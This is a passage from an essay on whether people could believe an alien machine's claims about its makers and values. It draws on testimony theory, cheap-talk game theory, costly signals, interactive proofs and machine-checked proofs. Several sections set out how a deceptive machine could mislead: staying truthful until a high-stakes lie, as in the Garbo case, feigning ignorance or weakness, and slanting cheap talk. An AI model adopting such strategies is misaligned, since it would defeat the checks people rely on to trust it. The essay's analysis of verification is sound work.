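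This defeater depends on Sam knowing both that his source is of a radically new kind and how testimony fails. Perrine changes the story to remove each piece of knowledge. In one variant, Sam finds the book without seeing who dropped it, reads that tigers ate some individuals exploring part of Asia, and naturally assumes that the author is human. The author is in fact a reliable alien, and Perrine holds that Sam now knows about the tigers. In another variant, Sam is four years old, recognises the alien as one from his television programmes, and believes the diary. Perrine thinks that he has knowledge too, because he hasn't yet learned how testimony can mislead.

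It is strange that a four-year-old can gain knowledge from a page when an adult reading it gains none. Perrine accepts this, arguing that the standards for knowledge rise as we learn more. That may be right as an account of knowledge, but it is no use as advice, since nobody can decide to know less. The variant with the unseen author has a more practical lesson, which is that if an alien machine could pass for a human online, people would give it the trust they have built up by dealing with one another.

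Malagutti (2023), in *An a priori Shift in Non-Reductionist Accounts of Testimony*, objects that Perrine has Sam apply what he has learned about the failures of testimony to all speakers, including aliens, but what he has learned about its reliability only to humans. Malagutti sees no justification for the difference. If both lessons cover only humans, Sam has no defeater and must believe the alien. If both cover everyone, he should trust the alien as much as he trusts people.

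Perrine answered in a private conversation that failures teach us what is possible in general, while reliability is a matter of rules of thumb that don't apply generally. We know a lot about which foods nourish humans, but that tells us little about what would nourish an alien. Malagutti finds it arbitrary to limit the rules of thumb to humans, rather than to one nationality or to rational beings in general.

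Perrine seems to be right on this point. One lie is enough to show that speakers can lie, but it takes a sample to show how often they do, and Sam's sample contains no aliens. Humans also resemble one another in ways that plausibly affect honesty, such as growing up among people who object to being lied to. Malagutti's stronger objection is that on Perrine's account every adult starts with doubts about testimony and needs experience to remove them, which sounds very much like reductionism. Perrine could insist that experience only removes the doubts and that the testimony itself justifies the belief, but Sam would still need experience he doesn't have. Lackey and Perrine therefore reach the same conclusion about Sam for different reasons.

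### A default trust that covers aliens

Malagutti defends a form of non-reductionism that would let Sam believe the alien. It comes from Tyler Burge, who argued in 1993 that we are entitled to accept what a speaker presents as true if we understand it and have no stronger reasons against it. This entitlement is a priori, meaning that its force does not come from experience, so it would hold even in a society where falsehoods outnumbered truths. Burge reasons that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, and that one of reason's basic functions is to present the truth, whatever the speaker's personal interests. A liar uses reason against this function. Hearers may therefore believe a rational speaker until something suggests that it is using its reason for other purposes.

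The argument has no premise about humans, and Malagutti applies it to a spoken version of Lackey's case, in which an alien tells a man called George, in what sounds like English, that she had oranges for breakfast. George understands her and she seems to be stating a fact, so he may believe her. The possibilities Lackey raises then threaten his belief no more than the possibility that he is a brain in a vat, which he doesn't have to rule out before trusting his eyes. Malagutti can think of only one selfish reason for the alien to lie about breakfast, and it is far-fetched. Orange juice might be the one thing that can hurt the aliens, and she might want to hide that.

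Critics say that Burge's argument is incomplete. An intelligible statement may well come from a process that aims at truth, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this does not show that the process is working properly. Malagutti dismisses some possible defeaters by appealing to facts that Lackey wrote into the story, such as the alien's reliability, but George has no access to those facts and neither would we.

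The defence also depends on the alien talking about something as trivial as oranges. On Burge's theory, we can lose our entitlement to believe a speaker whose interests conflict with telling the truth. It is hard to see what anyone would gain by lying about breakfast, but a machine might say "I wish you no harm" because it wants help, access to our computers or to be left alone. Someone could therefore accept Burge's theory and still have good grounds for suspending belief in the machine's claim about its values. A strict follower of Burge might ask for evidence that this particular machine wanted something from us, and a request in its message would be such evidence.

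### Can a machine testify?

Martin Kusch doubts that the diary case can settle the dispute. According to Perrine, Kusch thinks it is not obvious that Sam may regard the alien as a person capable of giving testimony. If he may not, the case doesn't test a theory of testimony. In an abstract published by the Austrian Ludwig Wittgenstein Society, Kusch adds that the case is so far from ordinary testimony that we have no clear-cut intuitions about it. This is a fair objection to using the case to refute a theory, but people who received a real message would have to form a view however unusual their situation was.

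The doubt is greater with a machine, because some philosophers think only conscious beings can testify. Green disagrees and gives the example of a computer-generated voice that phones to warn you about suspicious activity on your credit card. You can learn something from the call, and Green sees no point in inventing a category separate from testimony to describe it.

If we decided that an alien machine was not a testifier, we would have to treat its words like an instrument's readings, which would make them harder to trust. We rely on a bank's computer because we know roughly who set it up and why, and we can complain to the bank when it is wrong. Nobody on Earth would know what the alien machine was built to measure, or whether it was built to report its measurements at all.

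### When the machine addresses us about itself

Sam reads a diary that was not written for him. A machine that contacted us on purpose would choose its words for their effect on us. In some ways this would help, because we could ask it whether a story was history or fiction, and it would be behaving much more like an ordinary speaker than the author of a lost diary does. But deception, the least likely of Lackey's possibilities, would become the most serious one, because speakers deceive audiences every day, while a general custom of deceiving in diaries would be bizarre.

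Humans also punish each other for lying. Liars may lose friends, jobs or lawsuits, and most of them grew up knowing this. Several non-reductionists base their case on social arrangements like these. Mona Simion, for example, appeals to a social contract among speakers, and Malagutti objects that we have no evidence that an alien belongs to it. An alien machine might have no reputation here to lose, and we might be unable to reach it to punish it.

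The same difficulty affects what philosophers call the assurance view. Its defenders, including Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman, hold that when I tell you something, I take responsibility for its truth and invite you to trust me, as well as giving you evidence. But if you could never hold me to that responsibility, my assurance would be worth little. Sanford Goldberg adds that hearers still have a duty to choose whom they rely on, much as a client has a duty to choose a proper lawyer. If only one alien machine has made contact, we have no other source to choose.

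The machine may also be the only witness. George could look for orange peel or ask the alien's companions what she ate. But the machine's makers may be thousands of light years away, and nobody else we could ask would have met them. When people talk about themselves, we often accept them as the best authority, because they remember their own breakfast and feel their own headaches. We would need experiments to find out whether a machine has that kind of access to its own aims.

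Finally, far more would depend on the answer. Christopoulos (2019), in *A Theory of Epistemic Trust and Testimony*, proposes that hearers need positive reasons only in an unfriendly setting, and defines friendliness as a ratio:

**friendliness = perceived safety from error ÷ what the hearer has at stake**

Asking at a bus stop whether the bus has gone is a friendly situation, because a mistake is unlikely and would do little harm. Believing a machine about its intentions is an unfriendly one, because a mistake would be more likely and more harmful. The proposal is attractive because it lets us believe the alien about oranges while demanding evidence for what it says about its values. One could object that the stakes should affect how much evidence we want before we act, not how likely a statement is to be true. Either way, we should not entrust anything important to the machine on its word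 alone.

### "Maker", "serve" and "harm"

Even an honest machine could mislead us if we misunderstood its words. Burge allows hearers to presume that they understand what they seem to understand, which is sensible among people who learned to speak from one another. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue that this presumption would not work between the stars. On the account of language they adopt, words get their meaning from use in a context, so we could not learn an unknown language just by exchanging signals, without interacting in that context. Whyte, in *Mathematical SETIbacks*, gives a similar explanation of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a talking lion. On this reading, we have to see how speakers' words fit their behaviour to understand them.

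C. A. J. Coady argued that this need for interpretation gives us a reason for trust. If we met a group of Martians, we could learn their language only by assuming that what they said about the things in front of them was generally true. Coady concluded that any speech we can interpret must be mostly reliable. Peter Graham replied by imagining a community of honest speakers who understand one another perfectly, but whose failures of perception or memory give them mostly false beliefs about anything beyond their immediate surroundings. Coady's argument would support trusting an alien machine's remarks about a rock we could both see, but not its remarks about its makers.

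Words for things that both sides can observe are the easiest to teach. McConnell (2021) explains in *Communicating With Aliens* that a sender could transmit pictures as arrays of numbers and attach a code to each object in them. Photographs of nebulae would be especially useful because we could compare them with our own. Con Slobodchikoff worked out some prairie dog calls in a related way, by observing how they changed when a coyote, a dog or a person in a different shirt approached. McConnell doubts, however, that the method would work for inner experience. A sender could link the word "sweet" to a diagram of a sugar molecule, but a reader who had never tasted anything might not see the connection. McConnell expects us to understand messages about feelings and culture only partially at best.

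A sender can teach addition with a list of sums, and we can test a circuit by building it, so numbers and circuits seem safe by comparison. Whyte thinks that even mathematics is less secure than it looks. The Arecibo message, which astronomers transmitted in 1974, consists of 1,679 binary characters. Its recipients are supposed to notice that 1,679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, and arrange the characters in a rectangle to form a picture. Whyte argues that the concept of a prime number may once have had "open texture", meaning that its established use had not settled how to apply it to new cases. Aliens might have settled those cases differently, and so have a concept of prime numbers that doesn't lead them to our picture.

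If that can happen with prime numbers, it is much more likely with the words in the machine's three claims, such as "maker". The machine might have been designed by other machines, which were designed by still others, with living beings only at the start of the line. If it used "maker" for its immediate designers, it could sincerely say "My makers are alive and I serve them" even if its predecessors had wiped out those living beings.

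A picture would not settle what "serve" means either. If the machine sent a film of itself bringing food to one of its makers, it could be acting like a servant feeding an employer or a zookeeper feeding a caged animal. The difference is who may give orders and who may leave, which the film might not show.

Obvious cases of "harm" are easier to convey, since a sender could show a city before and after an explosion, but the disagreements that matter concern less obvious cases. A machine might say "I wish you no harm" and see no conflict with scanning our brains, preserving the recordings and disposing of the bodies, or with keeping us permanently on one planet, in comfort.

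McConnell suggests mapping how unknown words relate to one another, such as which are opposites and which differ in degree. This would narrow down their possible meanings, but two words can have similar places in the map and still refer to different things. The computer scientists Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan make a related point with an example of swapped words.

A probe that had listened to our broadcasts for decades would be more likely to use these words as we do, since it would have met "serve" in thousands of human settings. But people have never had to decide whether a machine can serve makers who survive only as recordings, so the probe would have to extend the word to its own case, and might do so in a way we would reject. We would do better to ask about particular events than to rely on the summary. For example, we could ask when a living maker last gave the probe an instruction,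 what the instruction was, what the probe did, and whether it has ever refused one. An honest machine could answer with times, places and actions, which are much easier to depict than loyalty.

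## Game theory: when an interested speaker can be believed

A machine that gives exact times and places for its makers' last orders could have invented them. Whether it would do so depends on what it wants from us. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a way to work out from a speaker's aims how far we can believe what it says.

*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes a sender that knows something about itself, which economists call its type, and chooses a message. A receiver sees the message but not the type, and chooses a response. The two are in equilibrium when neither could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different message, so the receiver learns the type. In a pooling equilibrium, every type sends the same message, so the receiver learns nothing.

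The origin claim, "My makers are alive and I serve them," could easily lead to pooling. Suppose we would welcome a faithful machine and shun a usurper. Both would prefer a welcome, so both would make the claim. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, so the claim should leave us exactly as unsure as before. The false offers Turchin describes raise the same problem, because an honest sender might word a genuine offer identically.

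### Cheap talk

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that the speaker loses nothing by sending and the hearer cannot check. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, explains that such a message really conveys that the speaker prefers what you will do on hearing it to anything else it could get you to do. By this reading, if the machine said "I wish you no harm", we would learn that it likes the way we behave when we think it harmless, which might be true of either a friend or an enemy.

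A hearer can believe cheap talk if the speaker wants exactly what the hearer wants, but a rational hearer ignores it if their interests are directly opposed. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases where their interests partly align.

We can apply their standard example to the filter claim. Let the truth be the share of civilizations that their own machines destroyed, and suppose that before the alien speaks we think any value from 0 to 1 equally likely. We want our level of caution about AI to match the truth. The alien knows the truth but wants our caution to exceed it by an amount *b*, the speaker's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between our level of caution and the level that side wants.

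With a bias of 0.1, the machine can't simply report the number. If we believed whatever it said, a machine that had seen 40 per cent of civilizations destroyed would say 50 per cent, to get the response it wanted. If we learned to subtract 10 points, it would add 10 more.

Vaguer messages can survive. Suppose the machine says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at *c*. We respond to each message with the middle of its range, which is *c*/2 for "low" and (1 + *c*)/2 for "high". A machine that has seen exactly *c* must have no preference between the two messages, so the response it wants, *c* + *b*, has to lie halfway between ours:

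***c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = ½ − 2*b***

At a bias of 0.1, the dividing line is 0.3 and our two responses are 0.15 and 0.65. The machine would do best to say "high" if it had seen more than 30 per cent of civilizations destroyed, and "low" if it had seen less. So if it told us that most civilizations it watched were destroyed by machines they built, we should take "most" to mean "more than 30 per cent". When the bias reaches 0.25, the dividing line falls to zero, which leaves no range for "low", and the machine can tell us nothing.

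*Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a rule for finer messages, in which each new dividing line is twice the last one, minus the one before that, plus 4*b*, where *b* is the speaker's bias. A third message is possible only when *b* is below one-twelfth.

| Speaker's bias *b* | Largest number of distinct messages | Dividing lines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 |
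| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none |

The ranges widen toward the top. A speaker that wants us to be more cautious is more informative when it reports a low danger, since that goes against its interest. These numbers are also upper limits, because there is always another equilibrium in which hearers ignore the speaker and it has no reason to choose its words carefully.

The calculation assumes that both sides know the bias. We can often estimate a human speaker's bias, for instance if we know that a salesman works on commission, but we would have no such knowledge of an alien. Asking the machine wouldn't help, because the answer would be cheap talk too.

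If we guessed the machine's bias wrongly, we could be badly misled. Suppose we assumed a bias of 0.1, and so responded to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, but the true bias was 0.3. The machine would then say "high" whenever the truth was above 0.1. If it had seen machines destroy 15 per cent of civilizations, we would act as if the figure were 65 per cent. With a true bias above 0.4, it would say "high" whatever it had seen. The machine could also be biased in the opposite direction, playing down the danger because it wanted us to build AI quickly.

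Crawford raises a more general doubt about whether people reach equilibrium. They do so by learning from similar situations or by long chains of reasoning about one another, and experiments suggest that they seldom reason that way in new situations. First contact would be radically new. Crawford prefers models in which people start from a simple picture, such as a speaker who tells the truth, and think only a few steps beyond it. In these models a message can influence hearers even when the speaker's interests are opposed to theirs, so many real people might be swayed by an enemy's cheap talk that a rational hearer would ignore.

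We might learn more from the machine by asking it to compare things. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who earns the same whichever one the buyer takes. The buyer learns nothing when the seller praises both goods, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. Knowing which is better helps the buyer, and in the example it also helps the seller by raising the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds. A machine that wanted us to adopt one of its designs might tell us truthfully which of two was safer, even if we couldn't believe it when it called them both safe. But Wolitzky warns that this honesty may be fragile, because even a slight preference between the goods could change what the seller says.

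When two speakers both know the truth, a hearer can sometimes keep them honest by responding to any disagreement in a way that both dislike. If the alien sent a program, we could run two copies and question them separately. But the copies would have the same aims and the same way of thinking, so they might tell the same lie without conferring.

### Telling the truth until it matters

Contact with a machine in the solar system would involve many messages, and we could check some of them. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed how someone should treat a speaker whose motives are uncertain. The speaker becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. A friend would do this anyway. An enemy that might pass for a friend also has reason to do it while the stakes are low, so that it will be trusted when the stakes are high enough for it to lie.

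Suppose an enemy would gain one unit by lying today but be exposed, while lying at some critical moment in the future would gain it 1,000. If it loses nothing by telling the truth until then, it should wait as long as it thinks the chance of that moment coming is greater than 1 in 1,000.

So we could often believe a machine's low-stakes statements without knowing what kind of machine it was. But for the same reason, those statements would not show whether it was faithful. If a usurper would have given us the same hundred correct facts as a faithful machine, those facts don't change the odds of which one we are dealing with. An enemy also has to be truthful only where we might catch it lying, so from the first day it could lie about makers thousands of light years away with little risk to its reputation.

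Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that in models of this kind, trust-building typically comes before exploitation, which then destroys the trust. They study a spy who waits before using secret information in order to seem ignorant, which makes the target less guarded. A probe that had understood our broadcasts for decades could similarly feign ignorance by asking us to teach it English.

Britain's handling of the double agent Garbo is a well-documented case of building trust for a single lie. Garbo was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who loathed Nazism. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, he approached the British three times in 1941, and they turned him away each time. He then persuaded German intelligence to send him to England as a spy, but went to Lisbon instead and made up his reports with the help of a guidebook. He told the Germans that men in Glasgow "would do anything for a litre of wine", and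 they apparently knew too little about Glasgow to notice the mistake. According to the National Archives' *Garbo*, his wife, Araceli, delivered some of the early messages herself and helped convince his handlers that he was in England.

The British finally brought Pujol to London in April 1942. He and his MI5 case officer, Tomás Harris, invented 27 sub-agents, or 28 according to MI5's general account of the war. They wrote the Germans 315 letters averaging 2,000 words each. In November 1942, one of the imaginary agents reported that a convoy in Mediterranean camouflage had left the Clyde. The report was true, and the convoy was part of the Allied landings in North Africa. The letter carried a postmark from well before the landings, but MI5 had timed it to arrive too late to be useful. The Germans replied that they were sorry about the delay but that Pujol's last reports had been "magnificent".

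Between January 1944 and the Normandy landings on 6 June, Garbo and his controllers in Madrid exchanged more than 500 radio messages. MI5 planned for him to warn them at 3 a.m. on the day of the invasion that troops were about to leave for France. The German operator was not on the air, so the warning did no damage, and Garbo complained angrily about the negligence. On 9 June, he sent the false report that the British had been preparing the Germans to believe. He told them that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come in the Pas de Calais, further up the coast. Germany kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions there through July and August. On 29 July, Garbo learned that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross.

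The Germans had some reason to trust Pujol, because he had given them accurate information on important subjects, which is how credibility grows in Sobel's theory. Their mistake was to give him full credit for truths that the Allies lost almost nothing by revealing. Other agents, also controlled by MI5, seemed to support his reports, and his story agreed with what Hitler already believed about the likely landing place. If an alien machine told us about a physical effect a month before our own laboratories were due to find it, we should give it no more credit than the convoy report deserved. We would learn more from information that helped us do something a hostile machine would want to prevent.

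Garbo is famous because the deception worked, so we can't infer from his case how often this strategy succeeds. His case does fit a general problem that Axelrod described in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979). Anyone who uses a double agent to spring a surprise risks exposing the agent, and so must decide whether to take that risk now or wait for a more important occasion. Axelrod also suggested that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large.

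One defence is to raise the stakes gradually, in the hope that an enemy will give itself away over something small. This should work against impatient enemies, but a machine that expected to last for millions of years could behave well for centuries. We would have to entrust it with something important before we learned anything about its intentions.

### Costly signals

Actions can be more informative than words if they are worthwhile only for those who have the quality being signaled. The economist Michael Spence used education as an example in 1973. Suppose that a degree raises a worker's lifetime pay by $100,000, and that the effort of earning it is equivalent to losing $60,000 for an able student and $140,000 for a less able one. Only the able students will get degrees. Employers can then infer ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful. If the effort were equivalent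 to losing $60,000 for everyone, everyone would get a degree and employers would learn nothing from it.

So how hard a signal is to send matters less than how much harder it is for one type than for the other. A cure for cancer would impress us, but an advanced machine might produce one in an afternoon, whether it was faithful or not. Even a gift that used a century of the machine's energy would not distinguish the two types if both could spare the energy equally well.

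We can think of better signals for the values claim, "I wish you no harm." The machine could teach us how to disable it or how to defend ourselves against its weapons. A machine that planned to attack would undermine its plan by doing this, while a harmless one would lose much less. But we would have to be sure that the defence had no hidden flaw and that the machine had no copies out of our reach, since a machine with a thousand copies would lose little if we switched one off.

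The origin claim is harder to signal. A usurper with no hostile intentions toward Earth could arm us as easily as a faithful machine could. We would need an act that only a machine whose makers are alive would be willing and able to perform. It is difficult to think of one other than putting us in touch with the makers, and a usurper might impersonate them.

We would also need to know what counts as a sacrifice for the machine. Employers know roughly what a degree involves because they have been students themselves. If an alien machine opened part of its memory to us and called this a terrible sacrifice, we would have only its word for that.

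In some models, lying itself makes the speaker worse off, and larger lies do so more, which can make messages informative. An alien machine's makers might have designed it to be averse to lying, but we would need evidence that they had and that the design still worked. If the machine had overthrown its makers, at least one of their safeguards had presumably failed.

### When silence counts against the speaker

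Economists also study speakers who can prove what they say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a line of research that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981. In their models, speakers may withhold information but can't lie, because hearers can verify whatever they disclose.

The main result is that speakers end up disclosing nearly everything. Suppose five used cars are worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000, and each seller can show buyers an inspection report for free. If nobody shows one, buyers offer the average, $3,000, for any car. The owners of the two best cars do better by showing their reports. Buyers then know that the other three are worth $2,000 on average, so the owner of the $3,000 car shows a report too, followed by the owner of the $2,000 car. The last seller may as well keep quiet, since buyers can work out that the remaining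 car is the worst.

By the same reasoning, if a machine could prove that its makers were alive and chose not to, we should suspect that they were dead. But this inference depends on several conditions that an alien might not meet:

- We must be able to check the proof. A film of living makers would not be enough, because a machine could fabricate one.
- We must know that a truthful machine would have proof. A probe that left home ten thousand years ago may have nothing to show us.
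- Disclosure must be cheap. Proof that the makers are alive might reveal where they live, and a faithful machine could refuse to give it in order to protect them.
- The speaker must know which answer we would like. As CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains, silence can be the safest choice for a speaker who is unsure of the audience's preferences. An alien might not know whether humans would find living makers reassuring or frightening.

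The second condition largely determines how much we could learn from the machine's silence. Suppose that a usurper never has proof of living makers, and that a faithful machine always shows any proof it has. If 90 per cent of faithful machines would have proof, a usurper is ten times as likely to be silent as a faithful machine. If only 5 per cent would, a usurper is barely more likely to be silent, and we should hardly change our minds.

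A broadcast's silence on a subject would tell us little, because the sender couldn't know what we would ask, but we could ask a probe for a particular kind of evidence and see whether it refused. We would still have to interpret a refusal correctly, and people in laboratory versions of this game tend to be not suspicious enough of speakers who say nothing.

### Would a powerful civilization need to lie?

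A common argument for trusting aliens is that a civilization able to reach us would be so far ahead that it would not need to lie, because it could take whatever it wanted and we could not hurt it.

The argument does remove some motives for lying. A machine that had nothing to fear from us would not have to invent living makers who might avenge it, and a usurper in that position might openly tell us that it had killed its makers. Suppose that a faithful machine would make the origin claim 90 per cent of the time, and that power reduced the chance of a usurper making it from 80 to 40 per cent. The likelihood ratio would rise from 1.125 to 2.25, which would still leave a lot of doubt.

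A machine that can reach us may still be unable to overpower us. A sender a thousand light years away can reach us by radio but take nothing, and a small probe might be easy to destroy. We also could not readily judge the machine's strength from its behaviour. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* shows that a strong state may pretend to be weak before a war because it would benefit from surprise if fighting broke out. If the machine made no show of strength, that would therefore not be clear evidence that it was weak.

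Even a speaker that is stronger than its audience may find deception useful. The Allies had the forces to invade France in 1944, but they deceived Germany anyway because it gave the landings a better chance. An alien machine might be so much stronger than us that deception wouldn't help it conquer us. But force can't replace deception if the machine wants something that depends on our beliefs. It might want to study how humans behave when they think they are safe, or to persuade us to give up AI without wrecking our society.

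The argument also gives the machine no reason to be candid. If nothing we did mattered to it, it would not care which message we received, so it would have no reason to take care to be accurate or to correct our misunderstandings. A speaker can also lie without fearing the hearer, as parents do when they tell a small child that the dead dog has gone to live on a farm. Cheap talk is informative when the speaker wants the hearer's response to fit the facts, and a machine could be immensely powerful without wanting that.

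## Proof theory: what can be checked without trusting the speaker

A speaker's motives matter only when we have to take its word. If the machine told us that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 equals 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287, we could do the multiplication ourselves, and the result wouldn't depend on who had suggested it. Unlike someone relying on testimony, a hearer who can check the reasons given in an argument doesn't need to know whether the speaker is sincere or competent.

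Most arguments are harder to check than a multiplication, and an advanced machine might make arguments too long for anyone to read. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how much a weak checker can learn from a much more powerful speaker that it doesn't trust.

### Proof by questioning

Mathew, in *Interactive Proofs*, explains the basic idea with two apples. Suppose you are colour-blind and the apples look identical to you, but a friend says that one is red and the other green. You take both into another room, flip a coin to choose one, bring it out and ask your friend which it is. Your friend will be right every time if the colours differ, but can only guess, and will be right half the time, if they don't. A liar therefore gets through *k* rounds with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds and about one in a million for twenty. After enough correct answers,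 you can be practically certain that the colours differ, even though you still can't see the difference.

An interactive proof is a procedure in which a checker tests a speaker's claim by asking questions. By the usual definition, an honest speaker can convince the checker of a true claim at least two-thirds of the time, and no speaker can convince the checker of a false one more than one-third of the time. The checker can make the chance of error as small as they like by repeating the procedure and taking the majority result.

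A more intelligent liar does no better with the apples, because intelligence doesn't help anyone predict a fair coin flip. But the liar must not see the coin, so a probe that could watch our laboratories might pass the test without being able to tell the apples apart. The method also requires messages in both directions, which would make it impractical with a distant broadcaster. It would work well with an alien program running on our own computers, since we could hide the coin from it.

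Random questions can also expose a false answer to a long calculation. Consider the statement "*x* or *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be true (1) or false (0). It is true in three of the four possible cases. The expression *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 in those three cases and 0 in the other, so its values add up to 3. Suppose the machine claims that they add up to 4:

1. We ask for a formula in *x* alone, with the two cases of *y* already added together. The correct formula is *x* + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, which would give the lie away. The machine sends 2*x* + 1 instead, whose values add up to 4.
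2. We choose a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 5, and put it in place of *x*. The machine's formula gives 11.
3. We put 5 into the original expression and add the cases *y* = 0 and *y* = 1. The result is 6, so the machine has lied.

The true and false formulas agree only at *x* = 0, so the machine had one chance in 101 of escaping. Here we could simply have added up the four cases. With 300 variables there would be more cases than there are atoms in the visible universe, but the procedure would need only about 300 rounds. Each round fixes one more variable at a random value, until we can evaluate what is left ourselves. (Real versions use remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers manageable.)

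A theorem that Adi Shamir completed around 1990, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, identifies everything that a checker can verify in this way. The theorem, written IP = PSPACE, states that two sets of problems are the same. IP is the set of problems for which a fast checker can verify the answer by questioning an all-powerful speaker. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer could solve, however long it took, with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

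Aaronson (2008) remarks in *Quantum Complexity Theory* that a superintelligent alien could convince us that White has a winning strategy in chess, if White has one. We would convert chess into a game played with polynomials, in which one side's best strategy is to move at random, and we would play that side. If the alien beat our random moves, we could conclude that it would beat any opponent.

The theorem covers generalized chess, played on a board of *n* by *n* squares, in which the number of moves may not exceed some fixed power of *n*. It doesn't strictly apply to a single board of 64 squares, because it describes how effort grows with the size of a problem. Without the limit on moves, games on large boards could go on for exponentially many moves, and most researchers believe that finding the winner would then lie outside PSPACE.

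### Alice and Bob without a common language

In an ordinary interactive proof, the two sides understand each other but the checker doesn't trust the speaker. Juba and Sudan (2007) asked in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* what happens when the two sides also have no language in common. In their example, an extraterrestrial called Alice contacts a human called Bob, who has a limited computer and a hard yes-or-no problem that Alice may be able to solve.

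Nobody could learn anything from an Alice who stayed silent or answered at random, so Juba and Sudan had to define a helpful one. Alice is helpful for a problem if some Bob with limited computing power could solve it by talking to her, no matter what anyone had said to her before. That Bob might already speak her language, even if ours does not.

They proved that for the hardest problems in PSPACE, a single Bob can succeed with every helpful Alice. He tries every possible interpretation of her replies in turn, treating the interpreted replies as answers in an interactive proof. If the interpretation is wrong, the proof almost certainly fails and he tries the next one. The search may take a long time, but he will hardly ever accept a wrong answer.

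Bob can succeed without understanding Alice completely. If she uses "left" to mean right and "clockwise" to mean anticlockwise, and nothing in the conversation reveals the swap, the conversation will make perfect sense to both of them. Juba and Sudan count this as a success because Bob could never tell the difference. The swap does no harm if he only wants to solve a problem, but it would matter if the swapped words were "serve" and "rule".

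Bob has no such protection for problems outside PSPACE. For any such problem and any possible Bob, some Alice is helpful to someone and still misleads him. The proof starts with an Alice who deceives Bob and constructs a second one. The second Alice gives the same deceptive answers to questions no longer than Bob's longest question to the first, but gives real help to anyone who begins with a longer string of zeros. She meets the definition of helpful because a person who knew about the zeros could use her, but Bob doesn't know about them.

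Even within PSPACE, finding the right interpretation may take far too long. If Alice responds only to messages that begin with a password of 100 binary digits, Bob can't do better than try every possible password, which could take about 40 trillion years at a billion attempts per second. Juba and Sudan showed that the time must grow exponentially with the length of the shortest adequate interpretation, unless PSPACE problems turn out to be easy for ordinary computers. But their result allows for Alices with any language. A sender that wanted strangers to understand it would choose a simple language and provide a primer, and we wouldn't need to search if a probe had already learned English.

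Juba and Sudan also describe a message that could demonstrate intelligence without any exchange. The sender transmits a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check, waits, and then transmits the solution with its working. For example, it could send the product of two very large primes and later reveal the primes. This would show that the signal was not noise and that the sender could explain what it had done, but not that the sender was cleverer than us, since it could have picked the primes first and multiplied them.

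### Which of the machine's claims could we verify?

In a second paper, *Universal Semantic Communication II*, Juba and Sudan (2008) extended their analysis from solving problems to goals in general, such as getting an unfamiliar printer to print a page. They proved that Bob can achieve a goal with every helpful stranger only if he can verify his success, or verify something else that guarantees it. He can check whether the printer has worked by looking at the page. But if Alice tosses a coin, enters one of two internal states depending on the result, and tells Bob nothing, he can only guess when his goal is to name her state.

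They also proved that if strangers might speak any language, any test that is reliable with every helpful stranger must also be reliable with malicious ones. If a malicious Alice could fool the test, someone could combine her with a helpful Alice, as in the example of the zeros, and the combination would count as helpful but still fool the test. So even if we were sure that an alien meant well, we would need tests as strict as those for an enemy until we understood its language.

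The origin claim, "My makers are alive and I serve them," is like the coin toss. What happened to the makers is a fact about the past, and we can't derive it from mathematics. A usurper could prove every theorem that a faithful machine could. Mathematics could help us catch an impossible story, such as a voyage whose dates imply a speed faster than light, but we couldn't use it to determine which of two possible stories was true.

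We could verify part of the support for the filter claim, "Most civilizations we watched were destroyed by machines they built." If the alien machine gave us a table of 10,000 civilizations, we could check its percentages but not whether the civilizations had existed. It might also offer a theorem that machines of a certain design, under certain conditions, eventually displace their makers. We could check the proof, then judge for ourselves whether our machines and circumstances met the conditions. The theorem could change our expectations about AI even if we thought the table was invented.

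These results apply to strangers about whom we know almost nothing. Juba and Sudan give an example in which Bob can test how much computing power Alice has, but only because he can assume that she is either a small program with limited time or a powerful one willing to demonstrate her ability. If we knew from other evidence what an alien machine was made of and how it worked, we might be able to run tests that would be impossible with a complete stranger.

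### Accepting proofs from a machine

People already accept proofs from machines without trusting the machines, by using proof assistants such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing such proofs is an excellent job for language models because it doesn't matter if they make things up. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again. The checker is also a small program, so people can examine it far more thoroughly than they could the model.

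These proofs can be very long. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the company's AI model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked version in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. People wrote only the one-line statement of what Claude had to prove. To accept the result, a mathematician needs to understand that line and trust the checker, but doesn't need to know whether Claude is honest.

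Claude has also proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the work, a project with the company Theorem in which Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs come to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), far more than anyone could read.

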